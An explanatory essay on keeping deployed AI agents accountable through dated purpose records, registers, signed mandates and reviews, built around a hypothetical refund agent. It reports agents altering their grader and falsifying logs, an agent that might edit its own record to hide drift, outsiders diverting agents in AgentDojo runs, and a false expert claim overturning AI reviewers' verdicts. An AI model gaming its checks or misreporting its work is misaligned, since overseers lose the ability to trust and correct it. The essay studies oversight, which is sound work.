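Treude and Baltes's check needs no new tools and can run automatically whenever a developer submits a change. Ghimire and Damian recommend also checking claims when someone first writes them, because slightly over half of the real path errors were there from the start. The shop could check several entries in its record too.

| Entry | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| The agent can refund up to $200 | Compare the entry with the limit in the payment system |
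| Every permission has a reason | List the agent's tools and look for any without an entry |
| Nine in ten requests are for less than $200 | Count last month's requests |
| The customer service manager is responsible for the agent | Look for the manager in the staff directory |
| People who are owed money take an offer of credit as a refusal | None, so a person has to ask customers |

A failed check shows that the record and the system disagree, but not which is wrong. If the payment system allows $500 and the record gives a lower limit, the finance manager may have approved an increase that nobody recorded, or someone may have raised the limit without permission. If software automatically changed the record to $500, it would hide an unauthorised increase. Treude and Baltes suggest letting a language model propose repairs after an ordinary program has found a stale reference. That works well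 for a renamed file, but a person should decide how to resolve a mismatched limit.

Ghimire and Damian recommend enforcing important rules rather than describing them. If the payment system rejects refunds above $200, the record needs to include only the reason for that limit.

### The agent register and its expiry dates

None of this helps much if nobody is responsible for the agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has four things:

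- an owner, identified by name
- a purpose of one line, in the owner's own words
- only those permissions that the purpose calls for
- an expiry date, when the agent stops if nobody has renewed it.

They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations discovered unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. The survey was conducted for a vendor of control tools, and they treat its figures as rough.

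A one-line register entry would have room for the refund agent's purpose, "Settle valid complaints within a day", but not for its reasons and rejected options. Even a company with hundreds of agents could complete such a register, and link the entries for its more important agents to full deployment records. Matching permissions to the purpose also gives the owner a reason to write it carefully, since a purpose as broad as "Handle refunds" could justify almost any tool that involves money.

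Ferreira argues that every agent needs an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down, and that ownership can be transferred. The shop could make the transfer part of its process for departing staff, so that the new owner signs for the agent before the old one leaves.

An expiry date stops an agent whose owner has left without handing it over, even if nobody notices the departure. Without one, a forgotten agent would normally keep running. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare expiry to a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it.

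Renewal risks becoming a habit. A company with 300 agents that each expire every three months would have 1,200 renewals a year, or about five every working day. Owners would soon approve them without looking, and the register would appear up to date even though nobody had checked anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly warn that a name in a decision record is only decoration if the record can change nothing.

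Stopping an agent suddenly can also do harm, which gives owners another reason to renew without thinking. If the refund agent expired on a Saturday night, customers would wait until Monday for their refunds. The shop could instead have an expired agent keep taking requests but pass every refund to staff.

Longer renewal periods for low-risk agents would leave owners more time to review the higher-risk ones. Each renewal could require the owner to look up a fact, such as the share of valid complaints settled within a day last month. The company could also count how many renewals led to a change or a shutdown. If 1,200 renewals in a row changed nothing, they were probably a formality.

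The register is an untested proposal, so the case for expiry rests on reasoning. Even careless renewal would catch an agent with no owner, because nobody would be there to approve the renewal. But it would do little to catch an agent that has drifted from its purpose under an inattentive owner.

### Why the agent should not edit its own record

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the system that monitors an agent, never the agent itself, to record what the agent did. They cite the 2026 OpenAI incident, in which agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs.

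An agent could ruin its deployment record without any such deception. When the record and the agent's behaviour disagree, changing either one removes the mismatch. In 20 of Xu and Wu's 80 runs with Codex CLI under the original instructions, the agent rewrote working code to match an outdated file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A refund agent with access to its record might instead edit the record to match its behaviour, replacing "credit only for customers who ask" with "credit preferred", and the next reviewer would find no mismatch.

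The agent can still suggest corrections in a separate list for a person to accept or reject. A model that maintains the configuration can add its reasons as new entries under its own name, as long as it cannot alter earlier entries or the purpose. This is somewhat less convenient, since agents may have made some of the prompt repairs that Ghimire and Damian observed. The shop could let a model correct harmless details directly, such as a file name. For everything else, the agent should be unable to write to the record, because it might not follow an instruction to leave the record alone.

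### What signatures and append-only storage prove

The shop can also protect the record from people who might want to change it later. In an append-only store, people can add entries but cannot alter or remove them. A common design works as follows:

1. Software computes a hash of each new entry. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered even one character.
2. The writer signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly this text.
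3. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link.
4. Someone outside the shop keeps a dated copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, a person who controlled the whole store could rebuild the chain from the beginning.

A reviewer can then establish which key signed an entry, what the entry contained, and that it existed by a certain date. The key identifies the manager only if nobody else could use it.

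The signature does not show that the manager was sincere. If the 60-day rule began as a guess, but on the day of deployment the manager signed an entry that gave the processor's fee as the reason, every check would still pass. The store also cannot reveal an objection that nobody wrote down. It does help reviewers by preventing a later manager from inventing the fee as a justification and dating it to the original deployment.

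### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies are already designing signed records of what people authorise agents to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. If someone wants concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts an "open mandate" with constraints, such as the seller and the highest price.
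2. A separate program with no language model in it shows the mandate to the user and obtains a signature.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent prepares the purchase and signs a "closed mandate" with its own key, which the open mandate identifies.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the signatures and every constraint, then issue receipts.
5. If there is a dispute, the mandates and receipts serve as evidence of what each party saw.

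The agent can draft its own mandate but cannot approve it. AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. *Mandato* refuses any action under an expired mandate and keeps language models out of that decision. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes mandates that list which actions need fresh approval. Each signed action then shows whether the agent relied on its standing mandate or a person approved that specific step. In the refund agent's logs, this would help a reviewer distinguish refunds a manager approved from those the agent made on its own.

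Mandates are much less useful as records of purpose. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, writes that an open mandate captures the user's constraints and goals. But sellers and payment companies check only the constraints. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, notes that these checks do not assume the constraints faithfully represent what the user wanted. Suppose the user wants to sit with a friend, and the agent drafts "two tickets, at most $150 each". The user signs without noticing that the draft does not require the seats to be together. Two seats at opposite ends of the hall would satisfy the mandate, and the evidence in any dispute would favour the seller.

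The design is also unfinished. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which says its members will review and develop it further. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card standards, has released its own draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would include services to register, retrieve and manage what a consumer authorised. AP2's specification does not include rules for keeping and retrieving evidence, although a reviewer of a two-year-old deployment would depend on them.

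The shop could borrow the separate approval step, the signatures and the expiry dates for its own record. It would still have to write the purpose and the reasons itself, because a payment mandate does not require them.

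## Judging behaviour against the recorded purpose

Software can check a signed payment mandate because the check covers only constraints. A review against a purpose needs judgement at several points, but it can still follow a fixed order:

1. Gather a sample of what the agent did, including the steps between each request and the reply.
2. Compare each action with the limits in force on that day.
3. Ask whether the actions served the recorded purpose.
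4. Check whether the assumptions behind the purpose and the limits still hold.
5. Give a verdict on each kind of behaviour and pass it to someone who can act on it.

Reviewers consider the purpose before the assumptions so that a change in the world does not excuse behaviour that nobody authorised. They can also reach different verdicts on different behaviours by the same agent.

| Verdict | When it applies | What should follow |
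|---|---|---|
| Serves the purpose | The agent kept to its limits and did what the deployer wanted | Nothing |
| Breaks a limit | The agent did something the deployer had ruled out | Find out how it could, and tell whoever set the limit |
| Keeps to its limits but defeats the purpose | Every action was permitted, but the result was not what the deployer wanted | Change the configuration |
| Follows the record, but an assumption has failed | The agent did as intended in a world that has changed | Ask those with authority to reconsider the record |
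| The record does not settle it | The record is silent, or careful reviewers could read it either way | Ask whoever has authority over the purpose, and add the answer to the record |

Reviewers need the last option. If they have to choose between pass and fail, they will fill any gap in the record with their own idea of what a shop should want, and readers will mistake that for what the shop wanted.

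### Gathering the whole run

An agent can send a customer a perfect-looking reply after doing the work wrong. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent looks up the customer, the order and the returns policy, confirms that the order is eligible, and then pays the refund. Mohammadi made 300 runs with one error each, such as a skipped eligibility check. The error left the reply unchanged in 200 of them.

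A small language model then judged the runs. When it was given only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of error, but it flagged the correct versions just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When it was given every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs.

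In 50 further runs, the agent's reply included a promise it had no basis for, and the model doing the step-by-step check caught only nine. A reviewer should therefore check the steps and the replies separately.

Labels in the logs are a poor substitute for either. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of software that labels agents' behaviour, found that a label could be correct under its own rule and still mislead readers about the run. The shop's count of closed requests is misleading in the same way, because it includes requests that were wrongly refused.

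A busy agent produces more conversations than anyone can read. For agents that trade on financial markets, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes that ordinary software keep the records and an AI auditor sort the cases, reconstruct timelines and draft findings. The auditor can read the records but not alter them. It uses a model from a different family than the trading agent's, because it might otherwise miss the same problems. The design is only a proposal, but it would suit a shop with thousands of refund requests a month.

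### Checking the limits one at a time

An AI reviewer's judgement about one limit can depend on which other limits it sees. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) asked models whether an agent's conduct broke a particular rule, and showed them either that rule alone or all 57 rules together. The models found fewer violations when they saw all 57. This comparison alone does not establish which answers were right, but people who want an AI reviewer to miss few breaches should show it one limit at a time.

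The reviewer also has to copy each limit exactly. *BMMS* (2026), a method for measuring whether models comply with written policies, sometimes lost exceptions when it extracted individual obligations from longer documents. For example, it kept one prohibition but dropped the exception for cases where compliance would enable a worse harm. Errors like this made the models seem to break more rules than they had. If someone shortened the refund agent's rule to "Do not offer store credit", the review would count it as a violation each time the agent offered credit to a customer who had asked for it.

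### When the letter and the purpose disagree

Legal philosophers distinguish the letter of a rule from its spirit. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about an apartment whose owner bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes breaks the letter of the rule without defeating its purpose, while one with bare but filthy feet obeys the letter and defeats the purpose. People take both into account when they decide whether a visitor broke the rule.

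The refund agent can also find itself in any of the four positions:

| | In line with the purpose | Against the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Within its limits | Pays a valid refund of $80 | Steers a customer who is owed $80 towards credit |
| Outside its limits | Pays a valid refund of $230 at once | Pays a false claim of $230 |

The valid refund of $230 is still a breach, even though the customer is happy. A good result in one case does not give the agent authority to waive the finance manager's limit. But if the reviewer finds many such cases, they should tell the finance manager, because the cases suggest that the limit now gets in the way of valid refunds.

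Company law has long dealt with the opposite case, in which somebody misuses a power without exceeding it. In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), JKX's directors could suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who had an interest in their shares. They did this to two shareholders six days before a general meeting at which both were expected to oppose the board. The UK Supreme Court held that the directors had acted for an improper purpose. Lord Sumption explained that the rule concerns acts within a power's scope "but done for an improper reason".

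A court applying this rule often has to work out why the directors were given the power. Walker Morris' *Directors’ powers* (2016), a law firm's guide to the case, notes that documents rarely state the purpose of the powers they grant, and suggests that directors write down their reasons when they use a power. A deployment record is more helpful than most company documents because it states why the shop gave the agent each tool.

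Lord Sumption calls the test for directors subjective, and where they had several motives, he generally looks for the dominant one. That test is hard to apply to an agent, because a reviewer can seldom establish why it did something. The reviewer can instead ask whether the agent's habit regularly produces the result that the shop gave it the tool for.

AI reviewers may pay too little attention to purpose unless asked about it. *Judge AI* (2026) compared a GPT model's legal decisions with those of judges and law students from earlier studies. In short explanations of its decisions, the model mentioned precedent 99% of the time and never mentioned policy. Judges mentioned policy in 16% of cases and students in 63%. Following precedent may be what a judge should do, and an explanation need not include everything that influenced a decision. The research on the apartment rule is also more encouraging,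 since earlier studies found that models and people apply such rules in very similar ways. Still, it takes little effort to ask an AI reviewer about the limits and the purpose in separate questions.

### Microsoft's intent profile

Researchers at Microsoft have built software that compares an agent's behaviour with its purpose. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, start from three trusted sources:

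- organisational intent (O), such as company policies, legal duties and security rules
- role intent (R), the agent's job in the organisation, including when it must pass a case to a person
- developer intent (D), the purpose and behaviour built into its instructions, tools and workflows.

When the sources conflict, the organisation outranks the role and the role outranks the developer, written O ≻ R ≻ D. A lower source can add detail on matters a higher one doesn't cover, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. If a vendor built the refund agent to suggest store credit whenever possible and the shop's policy is to return customers' money, the shop's policy takes precedence.

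The user's request is not a trusted source, because it may be mistaken or dishonest. According to *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), an earlier article on the same scheme, an agent should refuse a request that conflicts with the organisation's policies or the agent's role, or pass it to a person. If the request is allowed but unclear, the agent should ask what the user means.

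A model reads the three sources and condenses them into an intent profile with five parts. The refund agent's could look like this:

| Part | What it holds | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, expected outcomes and criteria for success | Settle valid complaints within a day |
| Function | Tasks and workflows the agent may carry out | Look up orders, assess complaints and pay refunds |
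| Tools | Permitted tools and the conditions on their use | Give store credit only to customers who ask for it |
| Data | Permitted sources and what the agent may use them for | Read order records to check complaints |
| Boundaries | Prohibited behaviour, and when to refuse or involve a person | Pass refunds above $200 to staff |

### Preserved intent and intent drift

Copty and colleagues define success and failure for a single run of the agent. A run has a user's request and a series of behaviours a₁, a₂, …, a_T, which include answers, plans, tool calls and changes to the agent's memory. Each behaviour aₜ happens in a context hₜ. The function C(aₜ, hₜ, P) equals 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile P in that context, and 0 if it is not. Then:

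- the run preserves intent if C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 for every step t
- the run shows intent drift if C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0 for at least one step t.

An improper request is therefore not drift. If a customer asks the refund agent for another customer's address and the agent refuses, the run preserves intent. The definition is also stricter than a permission check, since an agent can drift by using a permitted tool for the wrong purpose.

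The mathematics is simple because C contains the hard part, which is deciding whether an offer of credit was consistent with the purpose. Copty and colleagues do not assume that anyone can decide this perfectly, and their software approximates C with a language model.

The definition also applies to one run at a time, but the shop set some of its standards for the agent's work as a whole. It allows the agent to wrongly refuse up to 5% of valid complaints. If each wrong refusal counts as drift, an agent that meets this standard will still drift sometimes. A reviewer has to count the runs that drifted and compare the total with the deployer's limit.

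### How much the profile helped with requests

To test the profile, Copty and colleagues built a benchmark of requests to 35 invented agents, each with its own policies and configuration. Every request belongs to one of four classes:

- benign, if it fits the agent's purpose
- out of scope, if it is honest but outside the agent's job
- abusive, if someone is deliberately trying to use the agent for something else
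- malicious, if it has an explicit aim of attack.

A program assigned each request a class before a language model wrote the text. Automatic checks and a second model then rejected 113 of the 1,000 candidate requests. The researchers read 100 of the remaining 887 and agreed with the label on 98.

They measured performance with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that get flagged:

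F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 50 conversations contain a problem and a reviewer flags 40 conversations, 30 of them correctly, then precision is 30/40 = 75%, recall is 30/50 = 60%, and F1 is about 67%. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

One model classified the requests with three different kinds of background information.

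| What the classifier saw besides the request and its context | Macro-F1 | F1 for out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agent | 43% | 2% |
| The agent's configuration and the organisation's policies, unprocessed | 45% | 8% |
| The intent profile | 79% | 76% |

The unprocessed source material for the profile added only two points. The profile added another 34 (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 39.0). Most of the improvement in spotting out-of-scope requests came from requests that the classifier had previously passed as benign.

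A likely explanation is that a configuration describes an agent's job without stating its limits. An honest request just outside those limits looks harmless, and a classifier has to infer the limits each time. Whoever writes the profile infers them once and writes them down. But the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the clear layout and how much comes from having a model think about the agent's limits beforehand.

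### How much it helped with completed runs

The second experiment is closer to a later review because it judges what an agent did. Copty and colleagues used AgentDojo, an existing benchmark in which agents work with simulated email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace messages. They collected 10,536 runs, and in all but 97 an outsider tried to divert the agent from its user's task. The labels for whether the outsider had succeeded came from the state of the simulated environment afterwards, not from a model's output.

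Four monitors scored each run on how likely it was that the agent had been diverted. The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen diverted run higher than a randomly chosen run that was not diverted. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

| What the monitor compared the run with | AUROC | F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 |
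|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the run itself | 0.843 | 67.6% |
| The agent's raw configuration | 0.897 | 78.2% |
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor) | 0.909 | 93.5% |
| The intent profile | 0.949 | 83.8% |

The monitor with the profile was best at ranking runs, but AlignmentCheck had the better F1 when both flagged every run that scored at least 0.5. About one in four of the profile monitor's flags was a false alarm, compared with one in 25 of AlignmentCheck's. A different cutoff might have narrowed the gap, because the monitors used their scales differently. The ranking matters more for a reviewer who has time to read only the 200 most suspicious runs, but the false alarms would be a serious problem for software that automatically blocks flagged runs.

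AlignmentCheck could use the user's request as its standard because AgentDojo treats every user as trustworthy. The refund agent's customers, however, have no authority over its purpose. An agent that granted every refund request would score well against AlignmentCheck's standard even though it paid false claims.

### What the experiments leave open

The request benchmark was almost entirely synthetic. Models wrote the agents, their policies and the requests. Each organisation's policies were given as a short summary, whereas a real company's would be spread over many documents. Only 27% of the requests were benign. Most of a real shop's customers have ordinary requests, so false alarms could outnumber real problems even if the false alarm rate were low. In Mohammadi's example, if 5% of the support desk's runs contained an error, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct.

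The completed runs came from only four agents, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The runs tested whether a monitor could spot an agent that an outsider had diverted. Neither experiment included a case like the refund agent, which developed the habit of offering credit first while handling ordinary customer requests, without anyone diverting it.

The results also don't show whether recording reasons helps, because an intent profile contains the purpose and the limits but not the rejected options, the assumptions or the reason for a limit. The improvement from 45% to 79% is therefore a good argument for stating an agent's purpose and limits clearly. Researchers could test whether reasons help too by adding them to half of the profiles and comparing the verdicts on borderline cases.

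There is an argument for recording more than an agent's purpose and boundaries. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of how people can direct agents in advance, says a deployer should also set out the values and commitments for judging an action when the rules do not settle the case. A reviewer who has only a profile must judge such cases by the wording of the purpose.

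### The store-credit habit, reviewed twice

The refund agent now offers most customers store credit first. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of 200 recent conversations in which the customer had a valid complaint, and finds the following:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The agent offered credit first, and the customer took it | 85 |
| The agent offered credit first, but the customer insisted on money and got it | 30 |
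| The agent offered credit first, and the customer stopped replying | 15 |
| The agent offered money, and the customer took it | 40 |
| The customer asked for credit and got it | 20 |
| The customer's own AI agent asked for credit and got it | 10 |

With only the configuration and the logs, the reviewer can establish that no refund exceeded $200, that the agent was allowed to give credit, and that 185 of the 200 customers (92.5%) ended up with money or credit. They can only guess whether the shop wanted loyal customers, more revenue or less work for its staff, and they have no stated assumptions to check. The only verdict they can defend is that the material doesn't show whether the agent served its purpose. In practice, many reviewers would treat 92.5% as a success rate, see no broken limits and approve the agent.

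The deployment record defines a complaint as settled when the customer has the money or another remedy they asked for. The 85 customers who took credit had not asked for it, so their complaints don't count as settled. That leaves 30 + 40 + 20 = 90 settled complaints, or 45%, even if the agent dealt with every one of them within a day. Including the ten requests from customers' software would raise the figure only to 50%, still below the shop's minimum of 90%.

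In this invented case, the purpose alone leaves the verdict open to dispute, because someone could object that a customer who accepts credit has chosen it, which settles the complaint. The rationale answers that objection. It records that the shop rejected the option of offering credit first because it expected customers to take the offer as a refusal to pay. A customer who thinks the shop has refused to pay may well accept credit as better than nothing.

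The reviewer can test that assumption by asking some of the 85 customers whether they knew they could have had the money. If most thought credit was all they could get, the shop was right. If most say they preferred credit, the customer service manager might let the agent mention credit, since the record lists such evidence as a reason to reconsider. The verdict on the past two years would stay the same, because nobody with authority had approved the change.

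The review therefore ends with three verdicts:

- In 130 conversations, the agent kept to its limits but defeated its purpose.
- In 60, it served its purpose.
- In the ten with customers' own agents, the record does not settle whether a request from software counts as the customer asking. The customer service manager should decide.

The shop should instruct the agent to offer money before credit, and contact the 15 customers who stopped replying, because it still owes them refunds. The reviewer should also find out why the agent began offering credit first. The cause may be a note it saved or an edit to its instructions. The reviewer should also ask whether staff read the 50 conversations they were supposed to read every month. The agent offered credit first in 65% of this sample, so anyone who read 50 conversations would have noticed.

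### Whether a vague purpose can justify any verdict

A sceptic could reply that the record worked only because its author had defined "settled" carefully. If the recorded purpose were as vague as "help customers", reviewers could cite it to either condemn or approve the agent.

Experiments show that the wording of a standard strongly affects AI reviewers' verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave models the same accounts of agents' behaviour with either a strict or a lenient version of a safety policy. The strict version might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, and nearly all changed in the expected direction. This is partly reassuring, since the models were following the policy, but a deployer's careless choice of adjective may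 decide the outcome of a review.

Rewording a policy without altering its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the variation that occurs when a model answers again. For three of the four small models in the main test, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive edit. A more capable model showed no such extra variation.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether behaviour complies with a detailed document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues asked three leading models whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the models interpreted the document's principles differently. The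 researchers had written the requests to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday cases would probably be higher.

A shop can use such disagreement to test its own record. Two reviewers separately judge the same 20 conversations against the purpose. If they often disagree about what the purpose requires, it is too vague for those cases, and they should report that the record is too unclear to judge them. This keeps reviewers from using a vague purpose to justify whichever verdict they prefer.

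European data protection authorities have faced a similar problem, because companies may not use personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. The Article 29 Working Party, the authorities' joint advisory body, set out how to judge this in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). A summary for companies, WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013), lists "marketing" among the descriptions to avoid and advises breaking general purposes into narrower ones. According to Hogan Lovells' *Article 29 Working Party Gives New Guidance*, a company whose original purpose was too vague must specify it again. The auditor does not choose it for the company, and an agent's reviewer should not choose the agent's purpose either.

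The opinion also gives four factors for deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the old purpose. They adapt well to behaviour that the deployment record doesn't mention, such as partial refunds for slightly damaged goods:

| Factor | Applied to partial refunds |
|---|---|
| How close is the new use to the original purpose? | Close, because it is a way to settle a complaint |
| What would the people affected reasonably expect? | Many shoppers would expect such an offer for a scratch |
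| How does it affect them? | Little, unless they needed undamaged goods |
| What safeguards protect them? | They are protected if the agent also offers a full refund |

Given these answers, the offers serve the purpose as long as the customer can easily choose a full refund. Another reviewer might weigh the factors differently, but the shop could see exactly where the two reviewers disagreed.

### Reading the record with hindsight

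Even with a precise record, knowing how things turned out can sway a reviewer's judgement. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people descriptions of hospital incidents and varied only what happened to the patient. When the patient died, participants held the staff more responsible than when there was little or no harm (average ratings of 3.25 and 2.99 out of 5) and chose punitive recommendations more often (67 times compared with 42). People with expertise in patient safety were also affected, but less so.

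*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* found a larger effect. In that study, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored the same diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

Some outcomes, such as customers giving up on valid complaints, are direct evidence that the agent is failing its purpose. But outcomes become misleading when the reviewer judges the people who set the agent up. Suppose a gang makes 150 false claims of just under $200 each. The limit now looks reckless. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a classic experiment, states the right standard, which is to use only what the decision-maker could have known at the time. The dated record shows that the shop had considered the cost of a single mistake. The reviewer can then ask whether the shop should have foreseen in 2024 that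 someone might make repeated claims, which is a fairer question than whether the limit turned out badly.

Hindsight can also change what the record seems to mean. After reading 130 conversations about unwanted credit, a reviewer may read every line of the record as forbidding it. They can guard against this by writing down what would count as success and failure before they open the logs. If they have already read the logs, they can at least try to judge as if they did not know the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew what had happened put its probability at 58.85% on average, and at 49.22% when asked to judge as if they did not know.

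AI reviewers have a related weakness. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models that could inspect an agent's whole run and use tools to verify its results. Adding one false sentence, which claimed that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the models had previously got right. On four of the five sets of tasks, the models were easier to sway into rejecting good work than into approving bad work.

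More evidence did not solve the problem. In 67% to 75% of the cases where the two Claude models in the test changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, they had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

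The shop should therefore give an AI reviewer the deployment record and the sampled conversations, but withhold earlier verdicts, complaints about the agent and the event that prompted the review. The reviewer can still see the record's list of what would count as failure, since it sets a standard without implying that the agent fell short of it. Once the reviewer has saved its verdicts, a person can compare them with the complaints and recheck any conversation where the two disagree.

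## When the original purpose no longer fits

The reviewer of the store-credit habit treated the recorded purpose as the right standard, which was reasonable because the shop still wanted what it had wanted in 2024. But a review can uncover four kinds of problem, and making the agent follow its record more closely solves only the first.

| Case | What changed | What the record contributes | What should follow |
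|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour drifted | The agent | The purpose and the rejected options, which show that the deployer did not want this | Correct the agent |
| An assumption lapsed | The world | The assumption, and the rule that depends on it | Reconsider the rule |
| Someone entitled to change the purpose did so | What the deployer wants | Who had the authority, and a dated entry for the change | Judge the agent by each purpose for the period when it applied |
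| The original purpose was a bad one | Nothing | Evidence of what the deployer wanted | Change the purpose or stop the agent |

Reviewers often cannot tell from the logs whether an agent has drifted from its purpose or been given a new one. Suppose a shop's refund agent begins to suggest a replacement item before it mentions a refund. If a note in its memory led to this, the agent has drifted. If the customer service manager decided that customers should get working goods wherever possible, the shop has changed the agent's purpose and the agent is doing its job. But if the manager gave that instruction over the phone and nobody recorded it, even a careful reviewer will report drift and may undo a legitimate decision.

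### Ariane 5 and a feature it did not need

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when an assumption stops being true and nobody notices. The rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, Lions's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to software that served no purpose on that rocket after liftoff.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. Before launch, the system has to align itself while the rocket stands still, which takes 45 minutes or more. On earlier Ariane rockets, a countdown could stop in its last few seconds, after the system had switched to flight mode. Engineers therefore kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the switch. This gave the ground equipment time to regain control so the team could restart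 the countdown without a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989.

Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this feature. Its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common, and it ran for about 40 seconds of each flight. The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity.
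2. The software tried to convert this value into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value was too large and caused an error.
3. The specification required the system's computer to shut down after any error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
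5. The rocket veered sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Engineers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The value that later failed did stay low enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

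Several project partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but Lions and the rest of the board found no reference to the justification in the code. They concluded that nobody had meant to hide the assumption from outside reviewers, but the volume of documentation had obscured it. The specification did not list the restrictions on the system's use either.

The board could explain exactly why the alignment function had originally run after lift-off, although that requirement was more than ten years old. It was less certain why the developers later kept the function. It presumed they had thought it unwise to change software that worked well. Chakrabarti attributes much the same caution to people who maintain instruction files.

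### Whether a better record would have saved the rocket

A longer record probably would not have helped. The board praised the project's documents as complete and traceable. The reasoning about the crucial variable was also faulty, because nobody had fully analysed which values it could reach after lift-off. An engineer who read the words "large margin of safety" would have been falsely reassured.

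A more specific record would plausibly have helped. The board believed that stating the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle in the specification would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. A note of the function's purpose might also have been enough, since a feature for restarting countdowns is useless after lift-off. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, lists switching the function off after lift-off among the corrections.

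Somebody would still have had to compare the stated limit with the new trajectory, and the partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the system's specification. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault even without recorded reasons. The board recommended better tests as well as better records. It wanted engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the code and to give justification documents the same attention as the code. It also wanted reviewers from outside the project to examine the substance of arguments, because a reviewer who only confirms that someone did an analysis will miss a bad one.

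People who deploy agents can repeat the Ariane mistake by copying a configuration. Suppose the shop opens a wholesale business and uses a copy of the refund agent there. Wholesale customers may store goods for months before opening them, so the 60-day rule could block most of their valid complaints instead of one in fifty. A deployer who reuses a configuration should check its recorded assumptions against the new use, even if the agent has worked well so far.

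### The 60-day rule after the fee has gone

The original refund agent can have the same problem even if it stays where it is. Suppose again that the payment processor dropped its fee for late refunds 14 months ago, and nobody at the shop acted on the change. The shop missed its own review trigger, but the agent followed the rule in force, so the reviewer should not call this drift.

The reviewer first confirms with the processor that the fee has ended permanently, and on what date, and then estimates the damage. If the shop receives 800 valid complaints a month and one in fifty concerns an older order, the agent has refused about 16 valid complaints a month, or 224 in total. These refusals were meant to avoid a fee that the shop no longer had to pay.

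This does not prove that the shop should drop the rule, because the rule may now serve another purpose. For example, it may be keeping out false claims, since staff find it harder to check a fault in something a customer has owned for a year. The shop could find out by having the agent pass requests about older orders to staff for a month. If nearly all of them are valid, the rule has no remaining use. If many are false, the shop could keep some limit, but it should record fraud prevention as a new reason with a new date. Otherwise a later reader would think that fraud had been the reason all along.

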